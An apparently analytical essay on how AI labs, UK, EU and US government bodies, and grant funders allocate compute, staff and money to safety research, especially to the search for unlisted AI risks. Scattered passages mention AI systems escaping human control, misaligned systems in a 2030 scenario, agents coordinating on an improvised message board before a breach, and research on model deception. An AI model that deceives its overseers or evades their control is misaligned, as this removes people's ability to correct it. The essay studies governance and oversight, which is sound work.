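According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

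The team published one substantial paper in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said that the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never returned to work at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that the supply depended on Sutskever's standing rather than on the public promise.

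Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the anonymous accounts, although he gave no figures. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by stressing rigorous testing and tight feedback. Kahn interpreted their response as a shift from theoretical work on future models to tests of models in development.

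OpenAI did not comment for that article, but it told a group of US senators that summer that it was keeping the commitment. It said it had promised to devote at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, and had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company.

The original announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and it described its safety work on current models as separate from and additional to the new team's work. Counting all "AI safety" work towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so nobody could prove in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise. However, the promise had already failed to protect the researchers' compute, because managers had still refused them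 chips.

OpenAI set up Superalignment to work on a problem it had already chosen, not to look for new risks. The company called that problem critical to its mission, put its chief scientist in charge and publicly promised the team a specific share of its computing power. A team looking for hazards not yet identified would have a much weaker claim to the same computing power.

### Proposals for larger shares

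Later proposals have mostly been for larger shares. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets cover salaries as well as compute, so a company could meet the target by hiring many people and giving them little computing power.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that sets minimum shares of compute for two uses, for example 70% for serving outside users and 25% for "transparent" safety work. That would leave 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. The purpose is to slow AI progress, and some of the freed chips would go to safety research.

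*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 19, 2026) proposes a capability threshold instead of a date. Developers would commit to giving safety 25% of compute by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which scores models' general ability on a single scale, and larger shares after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 appears to come from comparing an AI attack with Chernobyl. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every five points. A disaster as damaging as Chernobyl is then about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, above the hack, which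 gives a score between 203 and 208.

ptd concedes that this is heavily simplified. The cost of a reactor's safety systems is also poor evidence about how many chips alignment researchers need. The trigger is the better idea, because the share would rise when models became more capable, even if that happened earlier than anyone expected. It would need a rule for unreleased models, though, since a developer could pass 205 internally months before an outsider had a model to score.

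### Auditing the use of compute

A fixed share means little unless somebody outside the company can check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published two days before ptd's proposal, describes how an outsider might do so. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the owner, the model and the code or data.
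2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't, and estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has two separate jobs, checking that the visible chips did what the company said they did and making sure that there are no hidden chips. Looking for hidden chips matters less for a safety share than for a cap on capability research, since a company that wants to look generous has little reason to hide safety work. It would matter if the company left some of its capability research out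 of the total, which would make the safety share look larger.

Classification is the harder problem, because much safety work also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to over-count capabilities work, because companies will otherwise relabel it as safety work. Companies do have that incentive, but a strict definition could hurt open exploration. To find out what a new model might unexpectedly do, a researcher often has to draw out its strongest abilities first, and an auditor might reasonably classify that as capabilities research.

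Audits may also be too imprecise to verify these promises. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In their example of a company today, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and non-capabilities research only 4%. If the error means six percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the entire share for non-capabilities research. Such an audit could confirm a large cut in capabilities research, but not a doubling of safety research.

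### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic published a real figure in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic called compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

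Between July 13 and July 20, 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. This percentage excludes compute used to serve customers. Gan cites company accounts in which serving paying customers made up no more than 27–38% of compute spending. If research took about two thirds of the total, safety research received roughly 4% of all Anthropic's compute, the same share as in Dean and Larsen's illustration.

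Anthropic considers the 6% conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of total effort. That is fair, but the figure also covers only one week, and a large training run that started or finished that week could have changed the percentage without any change in the safety teams' work.

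Press reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research compute that AI agents used, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the agents' share of all research compute. Only the first reading concerns safety, and it would mean that agents use a larger share of their research compute for safety than the company as a whole does.

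The size of a developer's safety share can depend more on what it counts as safety than on the work it does. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all its work, monitoring alone would take a sixth of the new total, and OpenAI could come close to a 20% "safety share" without doing any safety research. Anthropic's stricter definition gives a less flattering but more useful number for outsiders. The company also plans to have independent evaluators monitor these figures.

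### Where more compute would come from

Every chip assigned to safety research is taken from some other use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research.

In Gan's model a developer divides its compute into shares for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

x + s + i = 1

The baseline shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. At any moment its rate is

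λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model at a given level of capability for a month, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

Half the learning at the baseline happens without dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns as that compute increases. Doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

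A regulator then tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If customers give up the compute, a constant safety share can be as high as about 15% within those limits.

Spending more of the safety compute early is better still, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger to come. Spending this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers follow from that scenario's judgements and are not forecasts.

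Moving a unit of compute to safety work from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than moving it from customers, because safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. But it also delays better models and the day when capability research ends and its chips can serve customers. The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of compute, the extra compute for safety should come from their share. Below that, some should also come from capability research.

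Anthropic's accounts suggest that capability research is the cheaper source of computing power for safety. At least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, research is the cheaper source whenever its share is above 64%, even if customers could use every chip that research gives up. A small cut to research delays progress less when research has a larger share.

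Two of Gan's findings apply directly to promises like OpenAI's. The first, front-loading, is the reverse of the last row in the table above, where safety researchers wait until the fourth year for most of their compute. The second is that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This is a useful answer to managers who would rather decide every quarter. But Gan makes three assumptions that were not true of Superalignment: the regulator can see how the developer uses compute, the regulator can enforce the split, and the developer has no aims of its own.

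### Reserving compute for exploration

Gan's *S* is a single stock of knowledge that reduces every danger in the same proportion, including dangers no one has identified. Real safety research is more specific. For example, a better test for biological weapons knowledge does nothing about a hazard that no one has noticed.

A small extension of Gan's model shows how much unlisted risks could matter. In the baseline, halving all the danger lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. If a third of the danger came from unlisted risks (an invented figure) and safety research halved only the rest, the chance would fall to about 60%. The true figure is probably between the two, because some general measures, such as monitoring AI agents, also help against unforeseen hazards.

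A safety share protects safety research as a whole from product teams and capability research, but it does not protect exploration from more urgent safety work, such as tests for tracked risks. A developer could raise its safety share from 6% to 25% and pass every audit while giving open exploration no compute. A bigger share would leave more room for exploration, but work on known problems can use a great deal of compute, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

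To protect exploration, a developer would have to reserve part of the safety share for it and define which projects qualify. The simplest test is whether the hazard was missing from the developer's list of tracked risks when the project started, and whether the researchers chose the topic themselves. Once a hazard has a name and a team, its compute should come from the rest of the safety share. Otherwise, work on earlier discoveries would gradually use up the exploratory reserve.

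A percentage is probably the wrong way to set the amount. An estimate by You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year at its current rate. If two thirds of that went to research, the 6% for safety would be worth about $1.6 billion, and a tenth of that would be $160 million a year. Ten explorers would struggle to use so much well, and managers would soon notice the idle chips. A guaranteed number of chip-hours per researcher would be easier to defend, provided it came with access to unreleased models and rose as models became more expensive to run.

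The guarantee would have to apply every quarter, so that the company could not postpone providing the computing power to a fourth year. Someone outside the research hierarchy, such as a board committee, should have to approve in writing any decision to take the chips back. An emergency such as the Hugging Face breach can be a good reason to borrow them, but the borrower should have to return the chip-hours by a fixed date.

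Outsiders could check much of this with the logs that Dean and Larsen propose, if each entry also recorded whether the hazard was on the list when the project began. Random sampling would help too, though slowly. Suppose exploration used 1% of the compute for non-capabilities research. A single disclosure with 30 sampled projects would have only a 26% chance of including any exploratory work, but a year of fortnightly disclosures would include about eight examples. Readers could use these examples to judge whether the researchers were looking for new risks or had gone back to testing for known ones.

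The auditor would also need a separate category for exploratory experiments that draw out a model's strongest abilities. If those experiments counted as capabilities research under a strict cap, the researchers looking for unlisted hazards would have to compete for chip-hours with the teams building the next model, which the protected budget was meant to prevent.

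## Government bodies that watch for new AI risks

A government body that looks for new AI risks has no product to launch, so its researchers do not compete with teams building the next model. But it depends on AI companies for access, and on ministers for its budget and often its research topics. The United Kingdom has tried several versions of such a body since 2023.

### A central function for horizon scanning

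In March 2023, the UK government decided in a white paper not to create a new AI regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, would apply a shared set of principles in their own fields. A hazard could then fall outside two regulators' responsibilities or develop where no regulator was monitoring, so the government also proposed central functions to support them. One would assess AI risks across all sectors, and another would look for emerging trends and risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, endorsed the central monitoring function and asked the government to apply established risk management practice to it.

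The UK government combined much of this work in one team, the Central AI Risk Function. The government's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, describes recruiting this multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor "existing and emerging risks" across sectors. Like OpenAI's Preparedness team, the team had to manage known risks while also looking for new ones.

The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a later guide for departments that build or use AI, mentions the team. The service encourages departments to log their AI risks and share the logs with the central team, so that officials can decide which risks to study more closely. Departments don't have to share their logs, which contain only risks that someone in the department has already recognised.

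Collecting logs from departments is much narrower than scanning the whole economy for new hazards. The team may have gone on scanning as well, since one page of guidance cannot show everything it did. March's account of exploration would predict this kind of drift toward narrower work, because departments could use a toolkit straight away and nobody was waiting for a list of hazards that had not yet been named.

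The team's purpose was to notice risks that no single department covered. Its own position became awkward in 2026, when the government abolished the science and technology department that housed it and split the responsibilities among three other departments, according to the archived page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

### The AI Safety Institute and its new name

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with an unusually open-ended aim. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Regular testing can reduce surprise about known dangers that arrive early, but the institute would need open-ended exploration to find dangers that nobody expected.

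Most of the work the department described was testing, in four areas: misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons; harm to society; weaknesses in the safeguards on AI systems; and loss of human control. It expected the list to grow. It also promised "exploratory research projects", especially on questions that companies neglected, and suggested a channel for academics and the public to report harms. It conceded that there might be fundamental limits to what tests could show about risk.

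On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* called this a "significant narrowing of focus" and doubted that anyone else in government had a plan for the subjects it dropped. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cites a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that attention was moving towards military and security uses.

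The societal harms on the 2023 list are the best place to check whether the AI Security Institute's scope narrowed after it was renamed. The institute's Societal Resilience team took up this area after the change, and *Navigating the uncharted*, published by the institute, describes what the team studies.

| Subject | On the 2023 list of harms to society | In the resilience team's plan |
|---|---|---|
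| Psychological effects | Yes | Priority, as emotional dependence on AI |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Partly, under emotional dependence |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Yes | Partly, as monitoring of the "information ecosystem" |
| Privacy | Yes | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not named |
| Fraud and crime | No, though cybercrime was under misuse | Priority |
| Overreliance on AI for critical decisions | No | Priority |
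| Instability in the financial system | No | Priority |
| Effects on jobs | No | Monitoring |

The critics are right about bias, but the institute also added topics such as financial instability. This risk goes beyond security in the ordinary sense because it comes from many AI agents making connected decisions and doesn't require an attacker.

Dropping bias as a subject does not by itself make the institute worse at finding unknown hazards, because researchers had documented AI bias long before 2023. It matters more that ministers removed the subject by announcement, because they could remove another the same way. The institute is also now less likely to be looking if AI bias later takes an unexpected form, perhaps because agents start making hiring or lending decisions at great speed.

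### Watching for risks beyond the priority list

The resilience team chose its four priorities from potentially serious harms that current or near-term AI makes possible. It considered only harms it could feasibly track, monitor and reduce. This limit is sensible for a small team, but it resembles OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable and has the same drawback for newly noticed hazards.

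The team says it is interested in monitoring "a broader range of risks", and it names the information ecosystem, the labour market, education, healthcare and justice. Because these are parts of society rather than particular hazards, researchers can notice things in them that they did not set out to find. In one especially open-ended part of its work, the team plans to map how people really use advanced AI, including uses that employers have not approved and applications that developers did not anticipate.

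In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, explains this approach by saying that the institute gets early access to some models, but certain risks appear only once companies and agencies are using them. Madry made a similar argument at OpenAI, and it has the same weakness here, since a map of public use leaves out hazards that arise before release. The institute is better placed than most to cover both stages because it also tests unreleased models, although testing a model by arrangement with a company is very different from watching what that company's agents do overnight.

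The team has more reason to spend time on its priorities, which have named harms and research questions, than on the wider monitoring, which depends on the team's interest. When the government described this monitoring and the exploratory projects of 2023, it set aside no posts, money or compute for either. A manager could therefore move everyone to work on fraud for six months without breaking a rule.

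The published funding totals do not separate testing from exploration. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the institute's initial funding as £100 million (about $125 million) and its American counterpart's funding as $10 million a year in mid-2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is an initial sum and the second is an annual budget. The institute also makes research grants, which have totaled more than £15 million.

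Money is only one limit on whom the institute can hire. Wallich describes rigid promotion structures and security clearances that can keep out experts who have not lived in the UK for long. Name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make it harder to recognise unusual technical skill. These rules exist for good reasons, mostly fairness, but they particularly hinder the search for new risks. A panel can compare ten specialists in biological weapons fairly easily, but will find it much harder to score someone who specialises in a problem its members have never heard of. The institute has won some flexibility to hire specialists faster.

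In 2026 the UK government moved the institute closer to the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reports that AI policy and dealings with the institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, a commentary by the consultancy Verdantix, a new AI Taskforce took responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and industrial policy. The taskforce was modelled on the group that bought Covid vaccines.

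The institute's warnings can now reach decision-makers more directly. Verdantix also says the taskforce reassesses evidence continuously, which should make it easier to act on a risk that was not in last year's assessment. But the officials who receive these warnings are also responsible for helping the AI industry grow, and the institute's position depends more than before on one prime minister's interest in it.

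### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and runs a general horizon-scanning programme, instead writes stories about the future that departments can use to test their plans. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), published with help from the institute, presents five of them. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

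The office developed its method in 2023, with more than 70 experts:

1. It chose five "critical uncertainties", matters that were both important and hard to predict, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate.
2. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

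For the 2026 version, the office reviewed the uncertainties, kept them broadly the same, and added job losses as a sixth. It also placed each uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Many of those would be nearly identical, so five stories cover a larger share of the distinct possibilities than 5 in 15,625.

The method is good at producing unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. A department that has planned for powerful AI and for hostile foreign relations may never have planned for both together. But the method cannot identify a variable that wasn't among the six it started with. Step 3 also removes whatever the participants find implausible, and many real surprises seem implausible beforehand.

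The office did not estimate how likely each scenario was. This stops departments from planning only for the most probable one, but it also lets them choose whichever one suits their existing plans. In the accompanying findings, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the office listed AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. It also expected that new harms could emerge but did not specify any.

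The office wants departments to use the scenarios both as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI and to challenge orthodox thinking. These uses can conflict, because if every department starts from the same five scenarios, those scenarios may become the orthodoxy.

### "A single version of the truth"

On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre is part of MI5 and brings in specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). MI5 already has two similar centres, one for terrorism and one for threats from hostile states.

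The centre will write "all-source assessments", which combine secret intelligence with public information, to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to McCallum, quoted in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He also promised the government "a single version of the truth", without which departments might offer competing views.

There is a good case for departments producing a joint assessment of new AI risks. A minister who receives three conflicting assessments during an emergency may wait for a fourth or choose the most convenient. Departments that disagree about whether a danger exists will also find it hard to agree on who should deal with it. Pooling evidence can also reveal a hazard that no department could see alone, for example when the police and the cyber agency each hold part of the evidence.

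The danger is that the centre could hold back a warning until its members agree. To illustrate how much this could matter, using invented numbers, suppose five groups watch for new hazards independently. Each has a 30% chance of noticing a real hazard in a given year, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none.

| Rule for warning ministers | Chance of a warning if the hazard is real | Chance of a false alarm if it is not |
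|---|---|---|
| Any one group can warn | 83% | 23% |
| Three of the five must agree | 16% | 0.1% |

If a real hazard appears in one year out of ten, only 29% of warnings under the first rule will be genuine, compared with 94% under the second. A minister would be right to trust the agreed warnings more, but under the second rule would get no warning of five out of six real hazards.

Instead of deciding by majority vote, analysts could publish one agreed assessment of the evidence and attach any serious dissent, naming the body that holds it. They could also send early signals separately, marked as unproven. Ministers would still get "a single version of the truth" about the evidence, while interpretations of it could differ.

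The groups are also less independent than this assumes. The AI Security Institute helped write the government's scenarios, contributes experts to MI5's centre, and was supposed to keep the Central AI Risk Function up to date. If its researchers overlook something, the same gap may appear in the work of all three. Ministers could then mistake agreement between several documents for independent confirmation.

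MI5's usual work will probably also influence what the centre looks for. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons, a risk that most developers already track. But McCallum also described AI itself as a risk, because people have never faced something that can out-think them. The centre is therefore not confined to human enemies.

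Harms without an attacker still don't fit easily within a security service's work. Pandith and Hess (2026), in *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, support the centre but argue that the speech underplayed how social media algorithms draw young people towards extremism. That harm comes partly from ordinary products working as intended. A centre that produces the only official assessment of AI threats would need to decide whether this kind of harm counts as a threat. If it decided not, other departments would need somewhere else to raise the problem.

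### The European Union's independent panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts to warn about new AI risks. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a *qualified alert* when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern and give a point of contact at the developer.

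The Commission may then investigate. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself, and if necessary require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. British officials have no comparable powers. Their institute is not a regulator, and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

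The conditions for an alert suit some new hazards better than others. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is right for an alert. "Concrete identifiable risk" is more demanding, because experts must describe the danger before they can send an alert. They must also link the danger to a model. That would be hard if agents from several companies together made financial markets unstable, because each developer could fairly say that its own model was behaving normally.

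Independence helps the panel choose its topics and disagree with officials, but it also means the members are outside the companies and have other jobs. They are likely to do best with hazards that have left some public evidence, unless the Commission uses its powers to get them more evidence.

### Two American proposals

The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, inside the Department of Commerce's standards agency. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, published a plan to expand it into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI+ would cost $67–155 million a year to run, roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's budget in mid-2025, plus $155–275 million to set up. Part of the setup money would pay for a computing facility secure enough to hold companies' unreleased models.

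The plan's most distinctive feature is its director's access to the president and the National Security Council. The director would be their principal adviser on AI risks and could put threat assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing. In an urgent case, the director could also call an emergency meeting of the council's senior committees, which would be much harder to ignore than a memo.

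These powers are for "imminent or critical" dangers. Someone with a puzzling transcript they couldn't explain could hardly use them, and the plan gives them no other route. The plan's staffing table divides people among technical research, security, policy and support, with no group for open exploration. The research group could do some exploration, but it would also have to cover a long list of known dangers.

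The Federation recommends multi-year funding, an initial five-year authorisation and an independent review after three years. This would protect explorers better than an annual budget, but under the illustrative odds used earlier, two explorers would probably still have found nothing by the three-year review. The plan also requires annual reports to Congress on performance measures. If those measures count discoveries, a small team could be at risk long before the review.

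In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a unit with a narrower job. It would forecast AI capabilities that matter for security, coordinate departments, and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They based their recommendations on three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and someone uses a model to develop biological weapons. All three are now standard concerns, so a unit that planned only for them would do little to discover new ones.

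Their other recommendations are more useful for discovery. They want officials to interview employees of AI companies regularly, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation, and to place auditors inside the companies. In their loss-of-control scenario, several employees are worried but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. An interviewer can ask about a hazard without knowing what it is. Asking "What have you seen lately that you can't explain?" would have taken little effort and might have revealed the improvised message board that an OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face breach.

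### Who must answer a warning

None of these designs includes a full duty to respond, with a named official and a deadline.

| Body | What it sends | Who receives it | Obligation to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Test results and risk assessments | Government and developers | None in its founding plan |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | Scenarios | Departments | None; use is voluntary |
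| AI Threat Assessment Centre (UK) | All-source assessments | Government | None in McCallum's description |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Qualified alerts | AI Office | The Act lets the Commission investigate but does not require it to |
| CAISI+ (US, proposed) | Threat warnings | President and National Security Council | None, though its director could call a meeting |
| AI emergency preparedness unit (US, proposed) | Emergency alerts | National security advisers | None in the recommendation |

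Governments understandably don't want to require ministers to act on every early warning. Evidence about new hazards is weak, most early warnings will be wrong, and a minister who had to act on each one would soon stop taking them seriously. But a duty to answer is much less demanding than a duty to act. By convention, the British government replies to reports from parliamentary committees within about two months, often to say that it disagrees.

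The Cabinet Office could apply the same rule to signals from the AI Security Institute. A named minister would have two months to state by letter who will look into the matter, or why nobody will. A false alarm would require only that letter. The institute would keep the replies so that a successor who saw the same signal could look up the government's earlier decision.

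## How funders can reserve money for open exploration

A foundation or research agency that wants to find unlisted AI risks can pay outside researchers instead of building its own team. But most AI safety funders publish a list of topics, invite proposals on them and rank the submissions. A researcher whose hazard isn't on the list can often still apply, but has to compete with people whose work the funder has already said it wants.

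### What funders do with unlisted topics

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described a plan to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research within five months, and more if enough good proposals arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

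Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. It set a "high bar" for three others and advised applicants to choose a different area if they could. Two of those three come closest to open exploration: conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning systems much smarter than people. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, but it gave priority to work inside them and set no minimum funding for other work.

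The funder acknowledged that its listed areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not present them as the most important ones. Choosing topics that staff can judge is sensible, but topics the evaluators have never thought about are then likely to go unfunded.

Researchers first sent Open Philanthropy 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Staff aimed to decide on full proposals within about two months. This process suits unusual ideas because researchers can learn whether the funder is interested before spending a month writing a full proposal. However, Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to one of two scenarios, both about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Neither scenario covers hazards that arise when every system does what its owner wants, such as a market crash caused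 by many obedient trading agents.

The list left more room for open exploration than this suggests. One area was which rules AI agents readily break and which they keep, and another was inputs that lead to misbehaviour in ordinary use. A researcher working on either could easily come across something nobody had listed, and the grant would have paid for the discovery.

The *Request for proposals* on AI governance from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had a similar exception. The call, which closed in January 2026, allowed exceptional proposals outside its listed subjects if they bore on catastrophic risk. It ruled out work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophes, which is hard to show for a newly noticed hazard.

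The UK's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers through its Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project. For harms to society, the institute named the same four priorities for its grants as for its own resilience team. Anyone whose work addresses AI's societal risks can apply, even if the work falls outside those priorities, but the institute has announced no separate share of the money for such work. The grants mostly add people to subjects the internal team already covers, though they could have been used to study the ones it leaves out.

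ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lets each programme director define a field and decide which teams to fund in it. The agency's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, started with £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. ARIA also makes smaller "opportunity seed" grants for ideas outside its main programmes, though still within a field that a director has defined. A director can back a project that a committee would turn down. But a director appointed for a strong thesis will spend most of the money on that thesis, and an unlisted hazard will be funded only if it happens to interest that director.

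Other funders set narrower topics. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) offers up to $1 million for research on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deception by models. Its broadest call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offers grants that can exceed $5 million for work on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from advanced systems. A proposal on an unlisted hazard could fit that call, but it would compete with proposals on every other topic. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) was more restrictive in an earlier call, planning eight to ten grants of $350,000 to $600,000, all on biosecurity or cybersecurity.

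### Why funders prefer lists

The funders have good reasons for concentrating grants on specific problems. Reviewers can compare fifteen proposals on the same problem and notice if one repeats an experiment that failed last year, which they can't do when the proposals cover fifteen unrelated hazards. Several teams working on one problem can also reuse each other's tools and check each other's results, which builds deeper knowledge than scattered grants do.

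Listing topics also helps funders recruit people who are new to the field. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from researchers who had barely thought about its topics, and gave them example projects. Someone moving over from computer vision can start work on "test whether this monitoring method works on agents", but would have very little to start from if asked to "find a danger we haven't thought of".

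These arguments justify putting most of the money into listed topics, but not all of it, since the twentieth grant on a topic will usually add less depth than the second. And if reviewers have trouble judging unfamiliar work, a promise to consider it alongside everything else may do little to get it funded.

### How reviewers score unfamiliar proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as reviewers, some expert in the disease and some from other fields, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it.

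A trained librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure novelty, the researchers counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. A proposal with many such pairs counted as highly novel.

The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. Almost all of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score, so reviewers seem to like moderately new ideas.

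A much smaller penalty would still hurt unusual proposals, because funders pay only for those at the top of the ranking. The school awarded prizes to 12 of the 150, or 8%. If average scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which roughly fits the data, a one-point deduction for looking strange would cut a typical proposal's chance of winning from 8% to about 1.5%.

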